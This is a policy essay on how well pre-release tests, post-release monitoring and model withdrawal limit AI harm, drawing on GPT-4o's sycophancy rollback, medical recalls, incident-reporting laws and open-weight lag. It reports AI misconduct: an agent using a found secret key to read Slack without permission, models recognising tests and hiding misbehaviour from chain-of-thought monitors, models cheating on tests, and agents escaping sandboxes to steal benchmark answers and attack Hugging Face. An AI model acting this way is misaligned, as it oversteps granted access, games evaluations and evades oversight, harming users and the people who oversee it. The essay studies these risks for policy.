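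The simulation was also good at finding specific faults, which a developer can address before release. In one task, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without permission. Astra searched for credentials like this more often than Sol did, even though it had fewer flags overall.

To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed an AI judge pairs of real and simulated work by Astra and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests but well above the 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

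The drop from 73 flags to 34 is too large to attribute to chance, but part of it may not reflect better behaviour. OpenAI identified misalignment by examining the models' chains of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour, so the monitor may have missed some of Astra's faults. OpenAI's employees also use Codex differently from the public, and the company treats the results more as a sign of risk inside the company than as a measure of safety outside it.

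Evidence on how well such tests predict what happens after release is thin. OpenAI found that models reasoned about grading and monitoring at almost the same rate in the simulation as in real use. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much harm the models do. The system card first appeared on the day of the launch, so its original forecast couldn't have included a comparison with public use. OpenAI could provide a much better check by publishing the forecast rate of severity 3 behaviour at launch and the rate its monitors found three months later. Ordinary pre-release tests have missed faults that users noticed quickly, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in 2025.

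Some tasks are also easier to make realistic than others. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make AISI's tests more lifelike. On ordinary coding tasks, models could barely distinguish the tests from real use, and the best was right only 62% of the time. But they could still recognise the sabotage tests, because a chance to sabotage safety research looks suspicious however realistic the tools are. Tests drawn from real use therefore work better for everyday faults than for the rare, high-stakes situations that worry people most.

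### Which risks tests catch

Tests are most reliable when they show that a model can do something dangerous. If a model breaks into a well-protected system and the testers have ruled out cheating, it has that ability, even if the test was unrepresentative. OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability is evidence of this kind. Tests also work well for detecting frequent faults, checking for known jailbreaks, and comparing two models on the same tasks.

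Pre-release evaluations are much worse at showing that a model can't or never will do something than at showing that it can. They easily miss failures that occur once in 100,000 uses, abilities that appear only with better tools, and deception by a model that can recognise a test. They are also weak on misuse that consists of harmless-looking requests, such as the email to an office worker in Narayanan and Kapoor's example, because only the criminal knows the purpose.

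A regulator should therefore give a bad result more weight than a good one. If a model shows a dangerous ability, the regulator should require strong safeguards from its developer, even if the model has behaved perfectly in every alignment test. A fault that occurs often in everyday use is less of a reason to delay a hosted model for months, since users would probably report it soon after release and the developer could correct it.

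## Whether harm is noticed soon enough after release

Correcting a model after release works only if somebody notices the problem before most of the harm is done. In the earlier illustration, a poor test stopped being worth its false alarms once recall averted more than about 82% of the loss. If a dangerous model would otherwise do its harm evenly over a year of use, somebody would have to notice the harm and withdraw the model within about 66 days to avert that much.

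Public use produces plenty of evidence. If people use a model 100 million times a day, it takes under an hour to reach the three million uses needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure under the 3/n rule. But the evidence is spread among many people, few of whom can see what the others have.

### Who can see what

A company that builds a model into a product knows what the product is for. The model's developer may know only that the company sends it a lot of requests, and if the weights are open, the developer may not even know that the company is using the model.

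The developer of a hosted model can see more of how people use it than anyone else, because every request passes through its servers. Its staff can't read them all, and most users wouldn't want them to. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Clio system sorts a batch of conversations into groups and has Claude label each group, which can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. But a conversation rarely shows what happened afterwards. If a man asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his medicine, the developer can see the chatbot's answer but not whether he stopped.

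Doctors, police, banks and victims are more likely to see the harm itself, often without knowing that AI was involved. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues would like developers of health products to eventually monitor patients' outcomes, but warn that each organisation's data may remain inaccessible to others.

Privacy is a good reason to keep some of these records apart. European law lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. OpenAI has normally kept business customers' requests for up to 30 days, and some customers can arrange for it to store nothing. When a judge in a copyright case ordered the company in 2025 to preserve conversations that users had deleted, it objected on privacy grounds. These limits protect people who tell a chatbot private details, such as problems in their marriage, but an investigator who suspects in June that a model has been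 harming people since January may find that the January records no longer exist.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o, and by Friday everyone had it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Dai and colleagues note that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of what went wrong.

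OpenAI published a fuller account three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In one stage of training, the developer's software scores the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

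Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs without real users, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while but had no test for it in its release process. It launched the new version because of the good test results, despite the testers' vague concerns.

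The A/B test was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery makes people like an answer. Flattery therefore raised the score that was supposed to reveal faults, so testing the update on ten times as many users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in it without exposing the problem.

After the launch, OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

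Monitoring will rarely go much better than this. Dai and colleagues point out that the fault affected all kinds of users and produced funny or alarming examples, which people shared online until OpenAI noticed how many had the same complaint. A fault that affected only a few users and gave them little worth posting could have lasted much longer. OpenAI hadn't announced the update, so users had to work out for themselves that the model had changed.

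A rollback also can't undo what people came to believe in the meantime. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode responded to a New York Times article about people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them "spiraling". Such harm can build privately for weeks, and a developer may first hear of it from a journalist.

OpenAI promised several changes afterwards:

- problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the numbers look good;
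- the release process includes tests for sycophancy;
- expert testers' impressions count for more;
- some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback;
- the company announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

Most of these changes improve testing before release. The sycophancy tests should catch the same fault if it returns. Letting testers' unease block a launch is more useful against faults nobody has thought of, but it is also the hardest promise to keep when a rival has just released something impressive.

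### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA also regulates medical devices and publishes records of their recalls, so researchers can count them. Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). As *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains, the maker has to show only that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, and doesn't need to run a trial on patients.

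*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43.4% came within a year after the FDA cleared the device, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

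Devices whose makers reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their past records, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This suggests that better testing before release would have prevented some recalls, although firms that validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways. The figure for early recalls needs caution too, because a device on sale for only a year couldn't have had a late recall.

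In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. Of the 903 devices they followed, 43 had a recall. The recall rate was 7.8% among devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% among those with one. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the risk of recall, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no link.

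The median time from approval to recall in that study was 458 days. This delay may be tolerable for a scanner that a hospital keeps for ten years, but in the same time a frontier model could do all its harm and be retired before anyone recalled it.

The study also matched the devices to American reports of problems and to safety notices in 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, about half, it found neither kind of public warning. Manufacturers may have discovered those faults themselves, or the search may have missed some reports. A low recall rate is therefore hard to interpret. It could mean that 94% of AI devices work well, or that nobody has yet noticed what is wrong with some of them.

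### Vioxx and the extra heart attack

More than 80 million people took the painkiller Vioxx between 1999 and September 2004, when its maker withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham (2004), a scientist at the FDA, told the US Senate that the drug had caused an estimated 88,000 to 138,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in America.

Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so doctors had little reason to blame the pill. Suppose 1% of a doctor's 200 patients would normally have a heart attack in a year, and a drug raises this to 1.5%. The doctor sees three heart attacks instead of two and suspects nothing. Among a million patients, the same drug causes 5,000 extra heart attacks a year, which would be obvious to anyone who counted all the heart attacks and knew how many to expect.

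Systems that depend on doctors to report suspicions are bad at finding this kind of harm. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) looked at the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. The first report linking Vioxx to a heart attack arrived in late 2003. The reports didn't cross the usual threshold for a warning until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. About 93% of the heart attacks in the database happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the danger had become public.

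Patadia and colleagues then examined health records from a network covering 30 million Europeans. These records include prescriptions and heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects a connection, and they showed a strong link between Vioxx and heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000. In practice, researchers might have had to wait another six to twelve months for the data. The method also didn't account for the possibility that people who took Vioxx were already less healthy.

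Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, partly solved that problem with British records. They compared each patient's use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's earlier use, which revealed the danger within two years of the launch. A more conventional comparison between patients took three years. The estimated increase in risk was 83% with the first method and 18% with the second.

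People can also misread the right numbers. In a trial that reached the FDA in 2000, 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on another painkiller, naproxen. The favoured explanation was that naproxen protected the heart, rather than that Vioxx harmed it.

An AI model could do similar harm by slightly raising the rate of something common, such as depression or online fraud. Nobody has the equivalent of those health records, because the developer has the conversations but not the records of what happened afterwards, which others keep. As a partial substitute, Dai and colleagues point to posts on a ChatGPT forum about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support. These posts grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and researchers could have spotted the increase almost immediately. But the posts don't show how many people use ChatGPT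 this way or whether it is good for them. A developer could learn more by giving a new model to randomly chosen volunteers first and comparing their wellbeing with other volunteers' over several months.

### Letting the public report problems

In the US, anyone can report a suspected reaction to a vaccine. A single report of heart inflammation proves little, but officials investigate if they receive many more than they would expect. Pilots and other aviation staff have a similar system for reporting safety problems.

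Dai and colleagues want something like this for AI. People would report bad experiences with a particular system, and whoever ran the scheme would look for patterns and act on them. The developer, a customer or an outside body could run it. A hospital, for example, could collect complaints about its AI note-taker. Dai and colleagues know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

The best-known public collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, consist largely of news stories about all sorts of AI systems. They show what can go wrong, but a regulator can't use them to work out how often a particular model gives dangerous medical advice. A better reporting scheme would still depend on people realising that AI had harmed them. Even with medicines, where patients usually know what they took, Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite estimates that more than 90% of serious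 reactions go unreported.

### What developers must report

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties will matter little until the Act's other rules for high-risk systems take effect. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents without undue delay.

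California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring frontier AI developers to report incidents (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI notes that the three states define "critical safety incident" identically.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Injury or death after theft of a model's weights or loss of control; a catastrophe; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely | Same as California |
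| Deadline | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours |

Three of the four kinds of incident in the state laws require actual harm, and an OpenAI accident in 2026 showed that this left a gap in reporting. During a hacking test, OpenAI's models broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack. On 10 August, an official from California's emergency office told a hearing that the accident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

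The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is far from clear whether the state laws covered the attack. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

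The revised FRONTIER Act in Congress would extend reporting to near misses, which seems right because they are much more common than disasters. If one escape in 50 injures somebody, a regulator who hears only about injuries won't learn from the other 49. But near misses are hard to define. AISI found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its tests, so a loose definition could give officials too many trivial reports to review. They could start with any case in which a model enters a real computer system without permission.

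California hasn't yet published any findings. Its emergency office must produce its first annual summary by 1 January 2027, and in August 2026 the state's register of reports listed none as filed (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Johnson (2025) notes that the summary will be anonymous, so the public won't learn which models were involved. Anonymity may make developers more candid, but a hospital choosing between two models won't be able to use the summary.

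A developer that breaks California's SB 53 faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. That is a very small sum for a large AI company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

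### Why incident counts don't measure safety

Ranking developers by the figures that California and other governments will publish would be a mistake, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, using driverless cars as their example. Companies testing these cars in California had to report how often the automated system disengaged. But one company might test on quiet suburban roads and another in the middle of San Francisco, so the safer car could have the worse record. Federal crash reports don't include the number of miles driven, and several reports may describe the same crash.

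The same problem would arise with AI models. Suppose one developer reports 40 incidents in a billion uses and another reports 10 in 100 million. The second has fewer incidents but 2.5 times the rate. Even the rates could mislead if the two developers have different kinds of customers, such as hackers and schoolteachers.

The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard developers look for them. Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't look hard has less to report. One that checks its logs carefully may appear less safe because it finds more incidents. Attention can also change the count substantially, as it did with the painkiller Vioxx, for which most reports came in after the heart attacks had stopped.

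The company that runs a system usually has the best data for a fair comparison, but it also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues cite a study that relied on Waymo's own mileage records to compare its cars' crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. They want companies to explain the data and assumptions behind such studies, and outsiders to repeat the work where they can. For AI models, governments could require developers to report total use along with incidents, and let auditors inspect a sample of the logs.

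### Harms that monitoring catches and misses

Monitoring works best when a fault is frequent, visible and easy to trace, as the flattery in GPT-4o was. A developer would probably learn just as quickly that its coding agent was deleting customers' files, because the customers would know what had happened and whom to contact. A developer that monitors closely and can roll back a hosted model within a day may prevent nearly all of the harm from such faults.

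Slow, widespread harms are more like those of Vioxx. If a model makes teenagers slightly lonelier or a million people slightly worse at checking facts, no single case will look unusual. Researchers might need two or three years of good data to find the effect, and by then developers may have replaced the model several times. Developers could still fix the fault in its successors if researchers can identify it.

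Some harms go unnoticed because the people responsible conceal them. A fraudster won't report that a model helped him, and the victim who received his convincing email may not know that a model was involved. A developer can look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, but a criminal can spread his requests over models from different companies so that each company sees only part of the plan.

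Monitoring helps least when a single event does all the damage. Near misses might give some warning, which is another reason to report them. Without that warning, the first sign that a model had helped someone spread a disease could be patients arriving at a hospital, and cutting off the user's access would not help those patients.

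## Whether a release can be undone

Even if a developer notices within days that a model is dangerous and withdraws it, the withdrawal may not undo the effects of the release. Copies of the model or its abilities may have spread beyond the developer's control. Users may depend on the model so heavily that removing it causes further harm. Some of the damage may also be permanent.

These problems don't always occur together. A hosted chatbot hasn't spread beyond its developer's control, but the developer will find it hard to withdraw if millions of people rely on it. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model at all, even if only a few criminals use it and almost nobody depends on it.

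### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model afterwards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer also can't watch for misuse, ban users or control who gets access. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI when it tested recent open-weight models for hacking ability.

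Some faults are discovered only after a model's weights have been published. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. In August the model drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could fix this in the next version, but not in the copies that people had already downloaded.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the researchers' simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but AISI's tests of other open-weight models are consistent with these results.

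Open-weight releases also benefit users. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and no developer can change or retire the model while the hospital is using it. This permanence is useful if the model is good, but it also means that developers can't recall the weights if the model turns out badly.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can't correct published copies of a model, so it has to make any corrections before publishing. Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, offering the model on its own servers before publishing the weights on 4 November.

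Moonshot had unintentionally taught the model to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It removed the security material and tasks but kept ordinary coding tasks.

The company then measured the effect with an in-house test that asks for working exploits of recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the published version and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

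The cuts reversed about a sixth of the improvement since K3. They also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but this matters little to an attacker who can try another target. Other people can also train the published model on the material that Moonshot left out.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both figures, which developers rarely do. It defends the release by saying that open weights shouldn't advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also measured 85.7% for an open-weight model from DeepSeek, so on this test K3.1 Pro added little to what people could already download. Maier points out that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models, because Moonshot used a private test.

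A bigger weakness is that the principle sets no upper limit. If closed models become twice as good at hacking, Moonshot's rule lets it publish a model that is nearly twice as good three months later. Each release looks harmless compared with the models already available, so the rule could eventually allow a model that nobody should ever publish.

### How abilities leave a hosted model

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights secret, another company can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. It sends the model large numbers of requests and trains its own model on the answers.

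*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much a small open-weight model could learn from solutions written by commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The small model could at first solve under 1% of the problems in a standard set of school maths questions. Training on questions and final answers raised this only to 3.4%, while training on the written solutions raised it to between 52% and 55%. On a harder maths test the gain was far smaller, from 11% with final answers to between 12% and 16% with written solutions. A small model can apparently learn a method quickly without becoming as capable as the model that wrote the solutions.

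A model distilled from another doesn't necessarily have the original's safeguards. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) argues that "capability is more portable than control", because the new model's owner decides what it will refuse, whether anyone monitors it and who can use it.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which models each company had used. China rejected the charge, according to the Associated Press (2026). Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers everywhere use it to make smaller and cheaper models.

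In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). A month earlier, the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. If the accusation is right, that order could stop Moonshot from collecting more of Fable's answers, but it couldn't remove what Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had already learned from them.

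Filters on a hosted model may limit what others can copy from it. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but much worse on hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters had blocked advanced hacking requests, so few of those answers could have entered K3's training data.

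This is plausible but unproven, and the protection didn't last long in any case. Within about three months, Moonshot's further training had raised the score on its own hacking test from 33.3% to 90.5% before the cuts.

### How long a withdrawal holds

If an open-weight model with the same abilities will soon appear, withdrawing a hosted model only restricts access to those abilities temporarily. How long the restriction lasts depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

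*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first scored as well. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking than for general ability. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. Using the group's measure of hacking ability, Barry reports a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

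| Measured by | Models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days when the weights came out |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model | General | 175 days when the weights came out |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
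| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025, so the gap it measures has narrowed. But public scores may make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap between laboratories longer.

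In the earlier example, a dangerous model would do its harm evenly over a year. Withdrawing it after 66 days prevents about 82% of the harm if criminals have no other model to use. If an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability comes out on day 120 and the criminals switch to it, the withdrawal prevents harm only from day 66 to day 120, or about 15% of the total. If the open-weight model comes out on day 210 instead, the figure is 39%.

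Refusing to release the hosted model has the same limitation, because it would prevent only the first 120 days of harm, about a third of the total. A strict approval system for closed models therefore achieves much less if nobody checks the open-weight models that follow. The White House's testing framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

A lag of a few months can still be valuable, and AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later.

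Withdrawing a model works much better against faults than against deliberate misuse. If a coding agent deletes its users' files, nobody will look for another model with the same fault. Withdrawal is more complicated when users like the fault.

### When users want a model back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Businesses that had built GPT-4o into their products could keep using it, but ChatGPT's users got no warning, and many were upset. Some had arranged their work around the model, while others missed its warmth and wrote about it as if they had lost a friend.

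Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI did so that month, but free users didn't get it back. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, and said users would get plenty of notice next time. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

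OpenAI removed GPT-4o because it had a newer model, not because it thought GPT-4o was dangerous, so it had little reason to resist users' requests to bring it back. A company that believed its model was harming people might have resisted for longer. But that April, OpenAI had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The people most attached to a chatbot may include those it is harming, and they will probably be among the loudest in asking for it back.

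OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because it still had the weights and the servers. Withdrawing a hosted model is therefore fairly easy to reverse, so a regulator who suspects serious harm can justify acting on weaker evidence than if the withdrawal were permanent. The effects are less easy to reverse for a business that has stopped work or moved to another supplier in the meantime.

### Buying the F-35 before the tests were done

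Some buyers become dependent on a product before anyone has finished testing it. The US Defense Department began buying F-35 fighters in 2007, soon after the first test flight, to avoid waiting through years of tests. When a test revealed a fault, the makers had to change the design for new aircraft and repair those already built.

In *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013), the US Government Accountability Office reported that the Department of Defense planned to buy 289 aircraft for $57.8 billion before developmental flight tests ended. The office put the cost of reworking aircraft from the first ten annual contracts at about $1.7 billion.

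The estimated repairs come to only about 3% of the purchase price, which might be a reasonable amount to pay for getting aircraft sooner, but repairs are cheap only if the basic design is sound. If tests had revealed a fault that nobody could repair, the department would have owned hundreds of aircraft it couldn't use as intended. Trained pilots, converted bases and allies waiting for deliveries would also have made cancelling the programme very hard. The department didn't approve full-rate production until March 2024, by which time the makers had built about 1,000 aircraft.

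A hosted AI model is much easier to repair than an aircraft, but its customers may have to adapt their own systems to the repaired model. A bank that has adjusted hundreds of prompts and checks to suit one model has to test them all again when the developer changes it, and the cost of that testing doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

### What keeping an option open is worth

Withdrawing an AI system can't bring back somebody who has died, or make criminals forget instructions they have already read. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied how to decide when one of the choices is permanent. Their example is whether to log or preserve a virgin redwood forest. A forest preserved this year can still be logged next year, but logging it can't be undone.

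Arrow and Fisher show that if better information will arrive later, a permanent choice is worth less than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits suggests, even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks. A permanent choice gives up the chance to use that information, and economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value.

An example with invented numbers shows how this might work for an AI model over two years. The model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Each year it is available, it brings society 10 units of benefit if it is safe and does 30 units of harm if it is dangerous, so its net benefit is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units a year on average. By the end of the first year, everyone will know whether it is dangerous.

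| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if the model is safe | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Offer a hosted model now, and withdraw it if it is dangerous | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Publishing the weights now is worth 4, which is better than nothing, but waiting is worth 8 because society avoids the second year of a dangerous model. Offering a hosted version is worth 10, so publishing immediately makes sense only if open weights bring more than 6 in extra benefits.

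If nobody learned anything during the year of waiting, the developer would face the same gamble at the end of it, and waiting would be worth only 2. The redwood example also leaves out the permanent harm that delay can do, as when patients die waiting for a drug. The option to wait is worth less if a rival is about to publish a similar model, because the rival will soon take away the choice that waiting preserves.

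### Adopting a powerful technology slowly

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply a similar idea to the whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). They consider a technology such as generative AI that would make many industries more productive, and ask how quickly those industries should adopt it. Their model rests on these assumptions:

- The new technology improves faster than the old one.
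- It may or may not be capable of causing a disaster, and nobody knows which. The longer people go without one, the less likely it seems.
- A disaster does more damage if more industries are using the technology, and some of them can't switch back to the old one.
- A company that adopts the technology bears only part of the damage it might cause.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that if it is, it has a 50% chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance that it is dangerous falls to about 11% after one year without a disaster and to 3% after three. Each year without a disaster therefore strengthens the case for adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster.

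They also find that if the potential damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Although delay then means giving up more, a more powerful technology would also do more damage in a disaster, and most of its benefits will still be there after a short wait. Companies left alone adopt too quickly. A tax on the technology helps, but one rate for every industry generally isn't enough, because a disaster would do more damage in some industries than in others.

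The weak point in the main version of the theory is its assumption that people become more confident simply because time passes without a disaster, even if hardly anyone is using the technology. Supporters of iterative deployment believe roughly the opposite, that people learn about an AI model mainly by using it. If they are right, slow adoption slows learning, and a year without a disaster is little evidence of safety when there are few users. The theory is more convincing about industries where a mistake would be hard to reverse, such as power grids, than about office work, where companies can find faults cheaply.

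Keeping AI out of hospitals and power grids for a few years would limit the damage if it failed there, but the delay wouldn't do much about a criminal who uses a model to design a pathogen, because he doesn't need anyone else to have adopted the model.

### Harm before release

The choice between publishing, hosting and waiting matters less if a model can do serious harm before its developer has released it to anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face. They were working for OpenAI's researchers, not customers, so blocking a public release wouldn't have protected Hugging Face. According to Stanciuc, the White House's tests take place before models reach the wider world, but an accident like this one could happen before those tests. The attack also prompted a House bill that would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026,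 *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

Hugging Face partly defended itself with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that criminals can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both points seem right, which suggests that open weights help skilled defenders more than they help hospitals.

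Stopping an internal model should be easier than stopping a public one, because no customers will protest, but undoing its work may be harder. If a model has spent three months writing a company's code and producing training data, the code and data remain after the company shuts it off. If staff later find that the model was deceptive, they have to check everything it worked on, including any newer model trained on its data. A company whose researchers do much of their work with an internal model will also hesitate to turn it off while a rival keeps using its own.

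By November 2026, staff at the leading companies were openly worried about this stage. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. They described unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale and increasingly difficult to control, even in internal tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can…*, lists three options that staff were debating:

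- keep future frontier models for internal use only;
- sell narrower products, with limited access for outsiders;
- stop training more powerful models.

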